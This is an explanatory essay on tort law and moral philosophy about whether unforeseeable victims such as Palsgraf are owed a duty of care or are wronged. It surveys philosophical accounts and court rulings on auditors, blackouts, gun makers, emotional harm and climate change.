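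Cardi and Michael Green, a reporter (principal drafter) of the third Restatement, replied in 2008 that the practical difference was small, because most conduct that creates a risk creates some foreseeable risk. Cardi had predicted in 2005 that section 7 would change the results of negligence cases "only at the margins". Judges who used to dismiss a case for lack of duty would instead dismiss it because no reasonable jury could find a breach or proximate cause.

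*Behrendt*, the concurrence in *Gipson* and the law of other countries all fit this prediction. According to *What is a Tort?*, a recent Harvard Law Review article, virtually all legal systems, including those of Germany and Italy, refuse compensation in negligence for injuries as improbable as Palsgraf's. But if the same people win and lose under section 7, it does little to return decisions to juries, and the best reason to adopt it is that judges would have to explain their reasoning more openly. The Arizona asbestos case shows that results can change considerably when a court accepts only half of the reform.

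Few courts have accepted all of the Third Restatement's approach to duty. By the Arizona court's count in 2018, only Iowa and Nebraska had adopted section 7, while California had adopted the general framework but kept foreseeability as a factor in duty. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, finds that some states still rely heavily on foreseeability when deciding duty, and considers the duty stage the most urgent place for reform in lawsuits over autonomous AI systems.

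## Whether an unforeseeable victim is wronged

A judge can rule against Palsgraf on proximate cause without settling the moral question of whether the guards wronged her. Suppose one of the guards had visited her a week later. He might have apologised, as people do to those they have wronged, or he might only have expressed regret that the accident had happened. On Cardozo's view he had nothing to apologise to her for, because the guards had wronged at most the man with the parcel. Several philosophers disagree, including one who thinks the court may still have decided the lawsuit correctly.

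### Duties to particular people

An act can be wrong without wronging anyone. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *What is a Tort?*, imagines someone dynamiting a beautiful ancient cave that no one will ever see. This is plausibly wrong, but there is nobody to apologise to. If the dynamiter has reason to believe that the blast will kill someone, he has a directed duty to her not to set it off, and he wrongs her if he does.

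Michael Thompson's essay *What Is It to Wrong Someone?* (2004) is a standard starting point for work on directed duties. Unlike "he did wrong", which is about one person, "he wronged her", "he had a duty to her" and "she had a right against him" each connect two people. Thompson treats the last three as different ways of expressing a single connection and asks how we should understand it. Jonker (2023) states the common assumption that you have a right that I do something if, and only if, I would wrong you by inappropriately failing to do it. If that is correct, Palsgraf's moral complaint depends on whether she had a right that the guards push more carefully.

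R. Jay Wallace offers a theory of who has such rights in *The Moral Nexus* (2019), and Lewinsohn (2024) gives a simplified version in *‘I didn’t know it was you’*. Wallace is a contractualist, here meaning that he judges an act by the objections that individuals could raise to it on their own behalf. An act is wrong if somebody's objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to an alternative, and each person with an objection that strong has a right that the agent not do it. The strength of an objection depends on what the agent could expect the act to do to that person. The man with the parcel could object to a rough push, but Palsgraf had no comparable objection because nothing suggested that the push would affect her. Wallace believes his theory is consistent with Cardozo's ruling.

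### Having the victim in mind

Wallace's view is attractive partly because we expect duties to help people decide what to do. A guard about to push a man onto a train can consider whether he will hurt the man or knock the parcel onto someone's foot. But his evidence indicates that a woman thirty feet away is safe. A duty to her seems not to help him decide what to do, so it is hard to see how he could have breached it.

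However, people can clearly wrong victims they did not expect. Lewinsohn imagines a man whose act unreasonably endangers whoever is in a certain building at noon tomorrow. The man has decisive reason to think that Hector will be in the building and Bertha across town, but Bertha is in the building and Hector is across town. If Bertha is hurt, the man can't excuse himself by telling her he had no way of knowing she would be there. And if the act somehow hurts Hector, his complaint is no stronger because he was expected in the building.

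Lewinsohn therefore reads Cardozo as requiring foresight of a dangerous position, but not of the person who occupies it. The agent owes care to anyone who actually has the feature that makes the act dangerous to them, such as being in the building, however unlikely it was that they would have it. Palsgraf loses on this reading because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing where she stood.

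Bertha's case is a problem for Wallace. Before the act, her chance of injury was as low as that of other people across town, so she had no stronger objection than they did, and Wallace seems committed to saying that nobody wronged her. He could try describing her as "whoever is in the building", since that person's chance of injury was high. Lewinsohn replies that we do not say a lottery winner's chances were good all along just because her number came up.

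Lewinsohn concludes that who counts as a victim is explained by social and institutional practices of holding people to account, not by people's interests or rights. If that is right, we should judge Cardozo's limit by how well it serves those practices. The limit would then be closer to what Andrews called "practical politics" than to a truth about what a wrong is.

### Cornell's wrongs without rights

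Nicolas Cornell rejects the assumption that Jonker describes. In *Wrongs, Rights, and Third Parties* (2015), he agrees with Cardozo that Palsgraf had no right that the guards take care for her safety when they pushed the man. He thinks they wronged her anyway, because their wrongful act injured her. Scott Hershovitz explains the reasoning in a 2017 review for the online journal Jotwell. Rights determine in advance what people can demand of each other, while being wronged gives someone special standing to complain afterwards. Cornell sees no reason why the people who are wronged must be the same people whose rights were violated.

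One of Cornell's examples is *Flanders v. Cooper*, a Maine case. A father alleged that a physical therapist had hypnotised his daughter to treat her jaw pain and had implanted false memories, which led her to accuse him of sexual abuse. The court dismissed his claim because the therapist owed duties about treatment only to the patient. Cornell accepts that the therapist had no duty to the father in choosing the treatment. But he thinks it would make sense for the father to resent the therapist and demand an apology for what the therapist had done to him, rather than to his daughter.

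Cornell's book *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart* (2025) adds more examples. Sandy Steel discusses several in a December 2025 review, also for Jotwell. In one, a worker who dislikes a customer falsely tells him that the South Bridge has reopened. A colleague overhears, has an asthma attack later that day, and tries to reach the hospital by the bridge, which is still closed. Cornell thinks the liar owes the colleague an apology, although he had no reason to take the colleague into account when he lied.

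Cornell lists the usual marks of a right to show that rights are missing in such cases. The person with a right can normally waive the duty, demand that the other person perform it and have it enforced. The duty also has special weight in deciding what to do, and having a right involves a characteristic experience. A promise to love someone lacks some of these marks, because nobody can properly demand or enforce love, yet a person who breaks the promise seems to wrong the other. Cornell also imagines a roofer who promises that a new roof will last twenty years, but it fails the next winter. The roofer owes a new roof and an apology, even though the promise concerned a fact about the roof and may never have required him to do anything.

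Steel is not convinced by these examples. A step-parent's promise to love a partner's child gives the step-parent a weighty reason to try, so it works much like any other promise. In the roofer's case, such a quick failure suggests careless work. Steel changes the story so that the roofer does everything properly and the roof fails after ten years because of an undetectable weakness in one piece of timber. Regret then seems appropriate, but blame does not.

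Steel also asks us to imagine that Palsgraf saw the scale about to topple onto her and could redirect it onto the railroad's employees. He thinks this would be permissible, which suggests she had something she could enforce against them, and Cornell himself treats enforceability as one mark of a right. The example is inconclusive because we might let an innocent person turn danger back on whoever carelessly caused it without thinking she had a right to that person's care beforehand.

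Lewinsohn points out that someone who thinks the guards wronged Palsgraf can say that they violated a right of hers. Each of us might have a standing right not to be injured by other people's careless acts, whether or not they could have foreseen the injury. If so, Cornell would not need to separate wrongs from rights in Palsgraf's case.

A larger difficulty for Cornell is deciding how far along a causal chain people can still be wronged. Hershovitz imagines that the therapist treats the daughter competently but breaches the previous patient's confidence by mentioning that the patient's father had abused her. The remark leads the daughter to falsely accuse her own father. While driving carefully to see his lawyer, the father hits a child who has stepped into the road too early. It is hard to believe that the therapist wronged the child. Cornell suggests in a footnote that legal systems may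 have reasons to cut off long causal chains, but Hershovitz replies that the problem is also moral, because it would be unfair for the child's parents to blame the therapist. Cornell therefore needs a moral counterpart of proximate cause, and he faces the same problem as Andrews in defining it.

### Duties fixed by the facts and by the evidence

These disputes are partly about what "duty" and "right" mean. Some philosophers think a person's duties depend on the evidence available to him when he acts, while others allow duties that depend on what the act will in fact do. In an example that Ramakrishnan borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a woman flips a light switch at home and a freak current electrocutes a man. She did nothing wrong if her duties depend on her evidence, but if they can depend on the facts, she did something to him that he had a right not to suffer.

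If a person's duty depends on the evidence available to them, this case supports Cardozo. The guards may have failed in their duty to the passenger, whose balance and parcel were plainly at risk, but they had no reason to think that pushing him would affect Palsgraf.

A duty that depends on the actual facts, rather than on what the guards could foresee, supports Palsgraf's claim, but even careful people would breach it. If the guards had a duty not to do anything that would in fact injure her, they would have breached it even if they had handled the man with perfect care and his parcel had slipped anyway. Cardozo's guard, who kicks what looks like waste paper but is actually dynamite, would breach it too. The duty also gives no useful guidance, because nobody can follow the instruction "do not push if the parcel contains fireworks" without knowing what the parcel contains.

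In *What is a Tort?*, Ramakrishnan mostly uses "duty" for requirements that depend on evidence and "right" for protections that depend on facts. In these terms, the guards infringed Palsgraf's right against injury without breaching a duty to her or wronging her. Cornell says almost the reverse, that they wronged her without violating her rights. Both writers separate things that Cardozo treated as the same, so their wording alone doesn't show how far they disagree. That depends on what each thinks the guards owed her.

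### The paraglider in the quarry

*Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims* (Slavny 2025) gives the most direct argument that someone can wrong an unforeseeable victim. In its example, Ali sets off an explosion in a quarry without putting up a fence. In one version, nobody ever goes near the quarry, but the explosion injures Cat, a paraglider whom an unforeseeable storm has blown in from miles away. Ali has not wronged Cat in this version, since he had no reason to expect anyone.

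In another version, hikers often pass through the quarry, so leaving it unfenced is careless. One of them, Bea, escapes the explosion by luck, but Cat is again blown in and injured. Slavny thinks Ali does wrong Cat this time.

Cat's chance of injury is the same in both versions. Similarly, in Cardozo's valise example, the guard's mistreatment of someone else's luggage did not increase the danger to the distant passenger. Slavny replies that the relation between Ali and Cat does change, because in the second version Ali injures Cat through carelessness. Slavny says he would rather have his arm broken in an honest accident than in a botched attempt to kill the person next to him.

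Slavny supports this with the idea of agent-regret, Bernard Williams's name for what people feel when they have caused harm, whether or not they were at fault. If Ali had no reason to expect anyone in the quarry, his friends could reasonably comfort him by saying he did nothing wrong. They could not say this if he had ignored the hikers' safety. Slavny also thinks that if Ali could apologise either to Cat or to someone he had hurt in a blameless accident, but not to both, he should choose Cat. Someone might object that the careless Ali should feel guilty only towards the hikers, but he could hardly say that to Cat.

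The example is persuasive, but Cardozo could perhaps accept it. Anyone in the quarry was visibly in danger, so on Lewinsohn's reading Ali owed care to Cat as soon as Cat landed there, however unlikely the landing was. Slavny replies that Ali was careless only because of the hikers, so the wrong to Cat still depends on a fault towards other people. This is a good objection to the view that the fault must concern the victim personally. It gives less support to Palsgraf's claim, because nothing about her place on the platform looked dangerous.

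Slavny considers two principles that could explain the wrong to Cat. Under the broader one, a person wrongs anyone he harms through a faulty act, unless the causal connection is too unusual. A swindler who picks a woman because he thinks she has no family would therefore wrong a relative he had no way of knowing about, if the crime traumatised that relative. The narrower principle adds that the harm must be similar enough to whatever made the act faulty. Cat's injury meets this condition because a blast might equally have injured a hiker. The narrower principle would not cover someone hurt in a landslide a mile away, after the explosion had set off two hidden weaknesses in the rock.

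Under the narrower principle, the guards did not wrong Palsgraf, because the risk of exploding fireworks is not what made it careless to push a man onto a moving train. Under the broader principle, they did wrong her, unless the chain of events was too freakish. Slavny thinks that if the guards did wrong her, the court could still have been right about negligence, because they would have committed the separate wrong of harming someone through a wrongful act.

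He also answers the worry that a duty to an unforeseeable victim cannot guide anyone. Ali could have respected Cat's rights without thinking about Cat, by building the fence he already owed the hikers. Likewise, the guards could have met a duty to Palsgraf by taking proper care of the man and his parcel. Such a duty is therefore easy enough to follow. But it never changes what anyone ought to do, so one may suspect that it merely identifies who can complain afterwards, a role Cornell assigns to wrongs rather than rights.

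### Which risk made the push careless

To apply Slavny's narrower principle, we have to know what made an act faulty. Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, deny that anyone can pick out the particular risk that makes an act negligent. They distinguish between being negligent without qualification, negligent towards someone, and negligent towards someone with respect to a certain kind of harm. Cardozo thought negligence was always towards someone, but Hurd and Moore defend the unqualified use.

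They can see why people think otherwise. A man who throws a rock at somebody and hits a window did not break the window intentionally, since what happened does not match what he intended. It seems natural to compare what a careless person risked with what he caused in the same way, and doing so seems to avoid the confusion over proximate cause. Courts first made this comparison in cases about statutes. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had ignored a law that required separate pens for animals, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The court denied him compensation because the law was meant to prevent disease.

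Unlike a statute, which can have one purpose, ordinary care guards against many dangers at once. Hurd and Moore argue that whether an act is negligent depends on all its risks taken together. Neither the risk to the parcel's owner nor the risk to the bystanders was enough to make it careless to skip the railroad's 60-cent precaution, but the two together were. There is therefore no good answer to which risk made the guard careless.

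A defender of the particular-risks view could reply that every risk in the total contributed, and that a careless person should be responsible for harm from any of them. But there is always a minute chance that a plain parcel contains explosives. If that chance belongs in the total, Palsgraf's injury came from one of the risks that made the push careless. The defender therefore has to exclude risks too small for a sensible person to notice. That is reasonable, but it makes the result in her case depend on a cut-off that does not follow from the idea of carelessness.

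Hurd and Moore also object that tying negligence to particular risks lets blameworthy people avoid paying for harm they culpably cause. This is more troubling when the person is very blameworthy. A clumsy push is a minor fault, and it can seem as unfair to hold the guards responsible for an explosion as to leave Palsgraf without compensation. Hurd and Moore's view also doesn't imply that the guards wronged her. Even if the guards were negligent, and negligence isn't tied to particular risks, we still need some test of causation to decide whether they are responsible for her injury.

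### Ramakrishnan on paying without having wronged

Ramakrishnan's main thesis in *What is a Tort?* is that tort law is not about wrongs to particular people. He thinks torts are rules that identify when one person morally owes another compensation. His central principle is that someone who culpably and foreseeably risks infringing a right against injury must compensate the person whose right he thereby infringes. This principle requires the kind of damage to be foreseeable, but it doesn't require the victim to be.

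He finds the same idea in the Italian civil code, which requires people who intentionally or negligently cause "unjust damage" to pay for it, whether or not they wronged the injured person. He also finds it in a remark Learned Hand made in October 1927, at an American Law Institute meeting that Cardozo attended. Hand said he had always supposed that people answer for the consequences of their acts to the extent that they ought to anticipate them.

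In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a builder investigates who owns a building so thoroughly that it is extremely unlikely that anyone but Alma does. He then carelessly destroys it, and a second owner, Bessie, turns up. He seems to owe Bessie compensation just as he owes it to Alma. Cardozo's defenders can say that Bessie was foreseeable as "an owner of that building". Ramakrishnan finds this artificial, and points out that a developer with permission from a house's only apparent owner can justifiably destroy it, even if a hidden owner never agreed.

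Cardozo's defenders have a good answer to this, which is that the general description "an owner" works in both cases. The builder is careless towards "an owner", whoever that may be, but the developer is not, because he reasonably believes that every owner has agreed.

It does not work in another of his examples. A factory's fumes unreasonably endanger the lives of nearby residents and also threaten a neighbouring piece of land. The factory's owner has excellent but misleading evidence that the landowner has consented. If the fumes damage the land, the landowner seems entitled to compensation, although the factory's owner was careless only towards the residents. This is a better argument against Cardozo, but our reaction may partly reflect the special protection the law gives land. Ramakrishnan agrees that a person who walks across someone's field by an innocent mistake also infringes her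 rights. The example is therefore less persuasive about injuries like Palsgraf's.

Ramakrishnan agrees with parts of both opinions. He accepts Cardozo's view that the guards did not wrong Palsgraf, but like Andrews he does not think this alone should defeat her claim. In his view, she loses because her injury was such an improbable result of the push.

Ramakrishnan disagrees with Cornell about whether the injured person needs a right. Suppose someone carelessly kills a rare wild animal that a zoo owner was about to capture. The zoo owner loses money, but she had no right to the animal, and Ramakrishnan thinks she is owed no compensation. He makes a similar objection to Slavny's narrower principle. If someone carelessly destroys a painting that its owner was going to sell for $5,000 to a dealer who would have resold it for $10,000, the owner and the dealer each lose $5,000, but only the owner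 can recover. Neither objection applies to Palsgraf, who had a right not to suffer bodily injury.

### What the guards owed her afterwards

An innocent agent may still owe something to the person he hurts. Ramakrishnan thinks that causing harm connects a person to it in a way that bystanders are not. He imagines a man whose kitchen switch unforeseeably destroys a beautiful nature reserve that belongs to nobody. Mild regret and limited repair might be appropriate, but it would be strange for the man to be consumed by guilt or take on a heavy burden of repair. Similarly, if the guards had been careful, they could still have owed Palsgraf an expression of regret, an honest explanation and some help on the platform. They would not have owed her an admission of fault or, on this view, full compensation.

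The case for an apology is stronger if the guards were careless. Slavny's broader principle and Cornell's view both support one, and Ramakrishnan concedes that Cornell's view may be more plausible about apologies than about compensation. Fornaro gives a reason to hesitate in *Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them*, arguing that wrongdoers owe correction because they failed to treat another person's moral status as a source of stringent reasons for action. The guards may have failed the passenger in this way, but it is harder to say that they failed Palsgraf, since they had no sign that the push concerned her. Even so, a guard who told her he was sorry only for how he treated the passenger would seem to have missed something.

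Compensation is harder to justify because it costs more. Slavny imagines that twenty friends were paragliding with Cat and the explosion injured them all. Ali could owe each of them an apology but not owe all of them compensation if the cost would overwhelm him. Slavny adds that there are further reasons for the law to limit payment, such as the difficulty of predicting claims from unforeseeable victims.

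The cost would not have excused the Long Island Railroad, since it could presumably have afforded $6,000 more easily than its guards could. If the guards wronged Palsgraf, the railroad's best moral defence is that a rule requiring payment to her would also require it in many other cases, and nobody could predict how many.

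## Legal limits when almost everyone is a foreseeable victim

Palsgraf lost because nothing about the parcel suggested danger to her. Many later plaintiffs could easily show that the defendant should have foreseen harm to people like them, but courts still rejected their claims. To do so, judges needed a limit other than foreseeability, as Cardozo himself did less than three years after *Palsgraf*.

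### Thirty-two copies of a balance sheet

In early 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that depended heavily on credit. They certified a net worth of about $1.07 million and gave Stern 32 numbered copies of the balance sheet. Stern was insolvent, but an employee had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger, and the accountants never checked the seventeen suspicious invoices behind that figure. Ultramares, a finance company, demanded a certified balance sheet before lending to Stern and relied on the one it received. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 against the accountants.

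In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) accepted that a jury could find the accountants' audit of Stern careless. The accountants knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to banks and other creditors, though nobody had mentioned Ultramares. A lender such as Ultramares was therefore a foreseeable victim of a careless audit, much as a pedestrian is of a speeding driver. Cardozo still rejected the negligence claim, because a slip could otherwise expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

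Indeterminate liability is different from large liability. If Stern had told the accountants that one bank would lend him $10 million based on the audit, they would have known the risk and could have charged for it or refused the job. With 32 copies in circulation, they could not know who would read the balance sheet, how much those readers would lend or how long they would rely on it.

Cardozo held that the accountants owed a duty of care only to their client and to anyone whose relationship with them was almost as close as a contract. *Glanzer v. Shepard* fit that exception. Public weighers had certified the weight of some beans and sent the buyer a copy, and the court held them liable when he relied on it and overpaid. Informing the buyer was the "end and aim of the transaction", whereas the audit of Stern was mainly for Stern. Ultramares could still sue for fraud, since an audit can be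 careless enough to suggest that the accountants did not believe their certificate.

Cardozo also distinguished physical forces, such as the defective car in *MacPherson*, from "the explosive power resident in words". The practical difference is that a defective car can injure only people in or near it, while any number of lenders can rely on the same false figure. Judges Crane and O'Brien, who had joined Andrews's dissent in *Palsgraf*, agreed with Cardozo this time. They evidently thought a duty to the world did not require accountants to answer to every reader.

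The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in an electrical company, relying on its audited accounts, and later alleged that the accounts showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty to people deciding whether to buy shares, even existing shareholders, because the purpose of the legally required audit was to help shareholders oversee the company. Lord Bridge said that a duty of care requires foreseeable harm, a sufficiently close relationship (called proximity) and circumstances in which a duty would be fair, just and reasonable.

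For decades many English courts treated these as a general three-part test, although Lord Bridge had warned that such terms were little more than convenient labels. The UK Supreme Court rejected that practice in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), a case in which police officers knocked over an elderly passer-by while arresting a suspected drug dealer. Judges need not ask again whether a duty would be fair if earlier cases already establish one, as they do for most careless acts that cause physical injury. They face that open-ended policy question mainly in new kinds of claim.

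### A city without electricity

On 13 July 1977 a failure in Consolidated Edison's power system left most of New York City without electricity for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, 77, lived in an apartment building in Queens where an electric pump supplied the water. On the second day he went to fetch water from the basement and fell on the dark, defective stairs. Con Edison supplied electricity to his apartment under a contract with him, but to the stairs under a contract with his landlord.

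Kaye (1985), writing for five of the seven judges of the New York Court of Appeals in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, accepted that such an injury might be foreseeable but held that foreseeability does not define duty. Courts must also keep liability within controllable limits, so Con Edison owed no duty to a person hurt in a common area who had no contract for the electricity there. She reasoned that if a tenant could sue, so could his guests, people making deliveries, shop customers and office workers, and the court would have no rational place to stop.

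The rule had the odd result that a customer could recover for spoiled groceries but a tenant could not recover for bodily injuries. In 1981 the same court had upheld a verdict for Food Pageant, a grocery chain that was a Con Edison customer and had lost food and business in the blackout. The jury in that case had found Con Edison grossly negligent, and the company could not dispute the finding when Strauss sued. A later decision applied the rule even to a shareholder in an apartment cooperative who fell in a common area, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Electricity-Supplier (Con Edison) Did Not Owe a Duty of Care*.

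Judge Bernard Meyer dissented. He agreed that policy could limit a duty but objected that the majority had only assumed that these claims would cripple Con Edison. The company could ask its regulator for higher prices or a lower return to shareholders, whereas an injured person might lose all his savings. Meyer wanted Con Edison to prove to a judge that it risked catastrophic liability before it could escape responsibility. Otherwise, he wrote, a company would be liable for less if its gross negligence injured more people.

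Kaye replied that the court was making a rule for future blackouts too and did not need a hearing to see what a citywide loss of power would do. This does not really answer Meyer, who was willing to accept a general forecast instead of an inquiry into the 1977 blackout. The majority did not estimate how many people had fallen on dark stairs, and there may have been far fewer of them than owners of spoiled food.

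### Gun makers and strangers' crimes

Unlike Con Edison, which ran the system that failed, a gun maker has no direct control over the person who fires the gun. In 1995 relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers, according to Cornell Sun's *judge leads gun liability panel* (2005). They argued that the companies had distributed guns so carelessly that many reached criminals. Most of the plaintiffs could not show who had made the gun used in the shooting. A jury awarded damages to only one survivor and his mother, against three of the makers. The federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether the makers had owed the victims any duty.

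In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's Court of Appeals unanimously decided that handgun makers did not owe shooting victims a duty of care in how they marketed and distributed their guns. Although it is easy to foresee that criminals will get some handguns and shoot people, the court stressed that the pool of potential plaintiffs was "very large" and that the connection between makers, criminals and victims was "remote", as Hausman reported in Small Arms Review. It also did not think the makers' relationships with dealers put them in the best position to prevent the shootings. The federal court applied this decision in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (Cardamone, 2001) and ruled for the manufacturers.

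The size of the pool of possible victims and the remoteness of the connection are different reasons for limiting liability. If size were decisive, a gun maker could escape liability even if it had knowingly supplied a dealer who sold to gangs, because the dealer's customers might shoot almost anyone. New York's courts have not adopted that rule. In *Williams v. Beemiller*, an appeals court let a negligence claim proceed and distinguished *Hamilton* because the earlier plaintiffs could not connect particular makers to the crimes, according to New York Appellate Digest (2013). The pool of possible victims was just as large in *Williams*. A large number of potential victims may therefore matter less when a plaintiff can trace the danger to the defendant's own choices.

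### How far grief extends

California's highest court relied mainly on foreseeability to limit claims for emotional harm after *Dillon v. Legg*, its 1968 decision about a mother who saw a car kill her daughter. *Thing v. La Chusa* showed how hard it was to maintain that limit. In December 1980 a car hit a boy, John Thing. His mother, Maria, was nearby but neither saw nor heard the accident. After her daughter told her about it, she ran to the road, found him bloody and unconscious, and thought he was dead.

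A driver could readily foresee a mother's distress at finding her child injured, but the mother in *Thing v. La Chusa* (Eagleson, 1989) lost her case. The decision held that someone who suffers only emotionally from another person's injury must be a close relative of the victim to recover damages. They must also have been present when the injury happened, have known then that the victim was being injured, and have suffered serious distress beyond what an unrelated witness would feel.

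By then, lower courts had spent twenty years working out which relatives a defendant should foresee. One court allowed a claim by a mother who heard a neighbour scream and ran up as someone pulled her small child from a swimming pool. Another rejected a claim by parents who reached their electrocuted child in less than a minute, because the current was no longer passing through him. Eagleson concluded that "there are clear judicial days on which a court can foresee forever", but that such foresight does not set an acceptable limit on liability.

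Eagleson drew on the legal scholar Robert Rabin, who thought foreseeability might limit claims for most physical harm tolerably well but did almost nothing to limit claims for other kinds of harm. A car can hit only the people within its reach, but the victim's parents, friends and colleagues may all grieve, however far away they are, and insurers find claims for that grief harder to predict. Eagleson also pointed out that relatives suffer when someone is hurt or killed, whether or not anyone was careless.

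He called his own limits "indisputably arbitrary", since an unrelated friend may suffer as much as a sister. Justice Marcus Kaufman agreed that Maria Thing should lose but thought the new rule would still lead to different results for people in nearly the same position. He argued that the older zone-of-danger rule, which covered people who feared for their own safety, had become arbitrary only when the court began to compensate people for fear about others. Returning to the older rule would be more consistent, but a mother who watched her child die would have no claim unless she had been in danger too.

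### All the children in Australia

In the cases so far, there were many possible victims, but the defendant could at least say that most people would never be affected. A defendant can't say that about climate change. Vickery Coal wanted to extend a planned mine in New South Wales, raising the total extraction from 135 to 168 million tonnes over 25 years. The extension would lead to about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, according to Cirillo's *A Minister’s duty to future adults about the environment*. It needed approval from Australia's environment minister. Eight teenagers sued on behalf of the more than five million children living in Australia, asking the court to stop the minister from approving it.

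In *Sharma by her litigation representative Sister Marie Brigid Arthur v Minister*, Bromberg (2021) ruled that the minister owed the children a duty of care when deciding whether to approve the mine, but refused to stop the approval. The duty required her to take reasonable care not to cause them personal injury, and Cirillo notes that it did not cover other kinds of harm. Bromberg accepted evidence that heat and bushfires in a warmer climate would injure many of the children.

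Australian courts consider many features of the relationship between the parties instead of using the *Caparo* test. Birchgrove Legal's *Case comment on Minister for the Environment v Sharma* (2022) lists seventeen. Bromberg thought several of them favoured the children. The minister controlled whether the extension went ahead, and approving it would be a positive act that exposed them to danger, as AUSPUBLAW's *Superimposing private duties on the exercise of public powers* (2021) explains. The children could do little to protect themselves. Bromberg did not think that the size of the group made the minister's liability indeterminate.

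But the extension would add very little to the danger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimates that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. At that rate, 100 million tonnes adds roughly one twenty-thousandth of a degree. Nobody could identify a child put in hospital by that much warming. Bromberg answered that each addition increases a risk that is already grave, and that a small one might help push the climate past a point where warming causes further warming.

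Allsop, Beach and Wheelahan (2022), in *Minister for the Environment v Sharma*, unanimously reversed Bromberg's decision, each giving separate reasons. According to Conventus Law, they agreed that Bromberg had been entitled to make his findings on the evidence, so they did not reverse him out of doubt about the science.

Chief Justice Allsop thought that deciding what reasonable care required would force judges to answer questions of high government policy, which they are not suited to do. He also thought a duty of care would fit badly with the environmental statute under which the minister made her decision. He added that her liability would be indeterminate, that she had little control over the climate, and that the children were not specially vulnerable in the way the law required.

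Justice Beach disagreed with Allsop about high policy. He ruled against the children because the connection between the minister's approval and their likely injuries was not close and direct enough, and because her liability would be indeterminate. He suggested that Australia's High Court might revise these requirements, but as a judge on an intermediate court, he had to apply them.

Justice Wheelahan found that nothing in the statute made the minister responsible for protecting the public from injuries caused by climate change, so there was no relationship that could support a duty. He also thought it would be seriously difficult to define a standard of care for such a decision. Finally, he was not satisfied that anyone could reasonably foresee that approving this extension would cause the children injury, as negligence law uses the word "cause".

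A private coal company could not rely on Allsop's concern about judges making government policy, but it could rely on Beach's objection that the connection was too indirect. In his last ground, Wheelahan questions whether the children were foreseeable victims at all. They were plainly foreseeable victims of carbon emissions in general, but whether they were foreseeable victims of this extension depends on how a court treats an addition too small to detect. Courts face the same difficulty when deciding whether to add up small risks to many bystanders.

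Beach's point about indeterminate liability is stronger than it first appears, because only one of Cardozo's three uncertainties in *Ultramares*, the one about the class, was absent. The group consisted of children alive when the case began, so the minister could in principle have listed everyone in it. But she could not have known how many would be injured, how badly or in which decade.

### Climate rulings since *Sharma*

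The Federal Court of Australia considered a much smaller group in *Pabai v Commonwealth* (2025). Two Torres Strait Islander leaders argued that the government owed their people a duty to set emissions targets based on the best available science and to protect low-lying islands from the sea. Justice Michael Wigney accepted that climate change was already seriously damaging the islands and criticised how earlier governments had set their targets. He still found no duty, largely because these were matters of core government policy. Since the islanders were a far smaller group than Australia's children and far more exposed than most Australians, the result suggests that group size was not the main obstacle to suing a government.

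Private companies have had less certain protection. In *Smith v Fonterra* (2024), New Zealand's Supreme Court refused to throw out a Māori leader's climate change claims against seven large companies before trial. A lower court had dismissed the claims, partly because everyone in the world both contributes to climate change and suffers from it. The Supreme Court wanted to hear evidence before ruling on such arguments, and it did not decide whether the companies owed him a duty.

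In November 2024 a Dutch appeal court went further, holding that Shell had a duty to help protect people from dangerous climate change by limiting its emissions. But it overturned an order to cut them by 45% by 2030 because it could not derive a specific percentage for one company. A court may find it easier to recognise a duty to a whole population when the claimants seek lower emissions rather than damages, because nobody has to count the victims. The court still has to decide what the duty requires, as the Dutch case shows.

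In 2025 a German appeal court dismissed a claim by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, against the energy company RWE. He said a melting glacier threatened to flood his house, and relied on a law that protects property, not on negligence. The court found the danger to his house too small but accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable to someone on another continent. Lliuya had asked RWE to pay only about 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, his estimate of its share of historical industrial emissions. Limiting each company's liability to its own share would make its total liability easier to predict without excluding any victims.

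In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights set a very high threshold for climate claims by individuals, so that people could not sue simply on the public's behalf. Four elderly women failed to meet it, but the court let their association sue for its members and ruled against Switzerland. Because this was a human rights case, the court could supervise the government's policy without deciding how much to pay each person. Cardozo's view that a plaintiff must sue for a wrong to herself leaves much less room for such a solution.

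### Whether the limits are arbitrary

Courts have replaced foreseeability with other limits on duty. They are more likely to find a duty when the parties had a prior relationship, when the harm was physical rather than financial or emotional, or when the defendant controlled the danger, and they also weigh policy. The table applies the three factual limits to five plaintiffs who lost.

| Case | Prior relationship | Kind of harm | Defendant's control |
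|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares* | None with the auditors | Financial | Over the audit, but not over who read it |
| *Strauss* | A contract for his apartment, but not for the stairs | Bodily | Over the power system, but not over the stairs |
| *Hamilton* | None | Bodily | Over distribution, but not over the shootings |
| *Thing* | None | Emotional | Over the car |
| *Sharma* | Disputed | Bodily | Over the extension, but not over the climate |

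None of these limits works well as a general rule. Requiring a prior relationship would explain nearly all five results, but it would also defeat the claims of most injured pedestrians, who have never met the driver. Favouring physical harm explains *Ultramares* and *Thing* but not *Strauss*. Control helps to explain *Hamilton* but not why a driver owed Maria Thing no duty. Judges therefore rely on policy to decide when each limit applies, much as Andrews said they did when he called proximate cause "practical politics".

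Critics object that policy lets judges draw lines wherever they like. Cavanaugh's *A New Tort in California* discusses an earlier ruling that barred unmarried partners from claiming for emotional distress. Cavanaugh argues that foreseeability, despite its shortcomings, is better than inadequate policy reasons and arbitrary distinctions. It is also hard to tell an injured person that she would have a claim if fewer people had been hurt.

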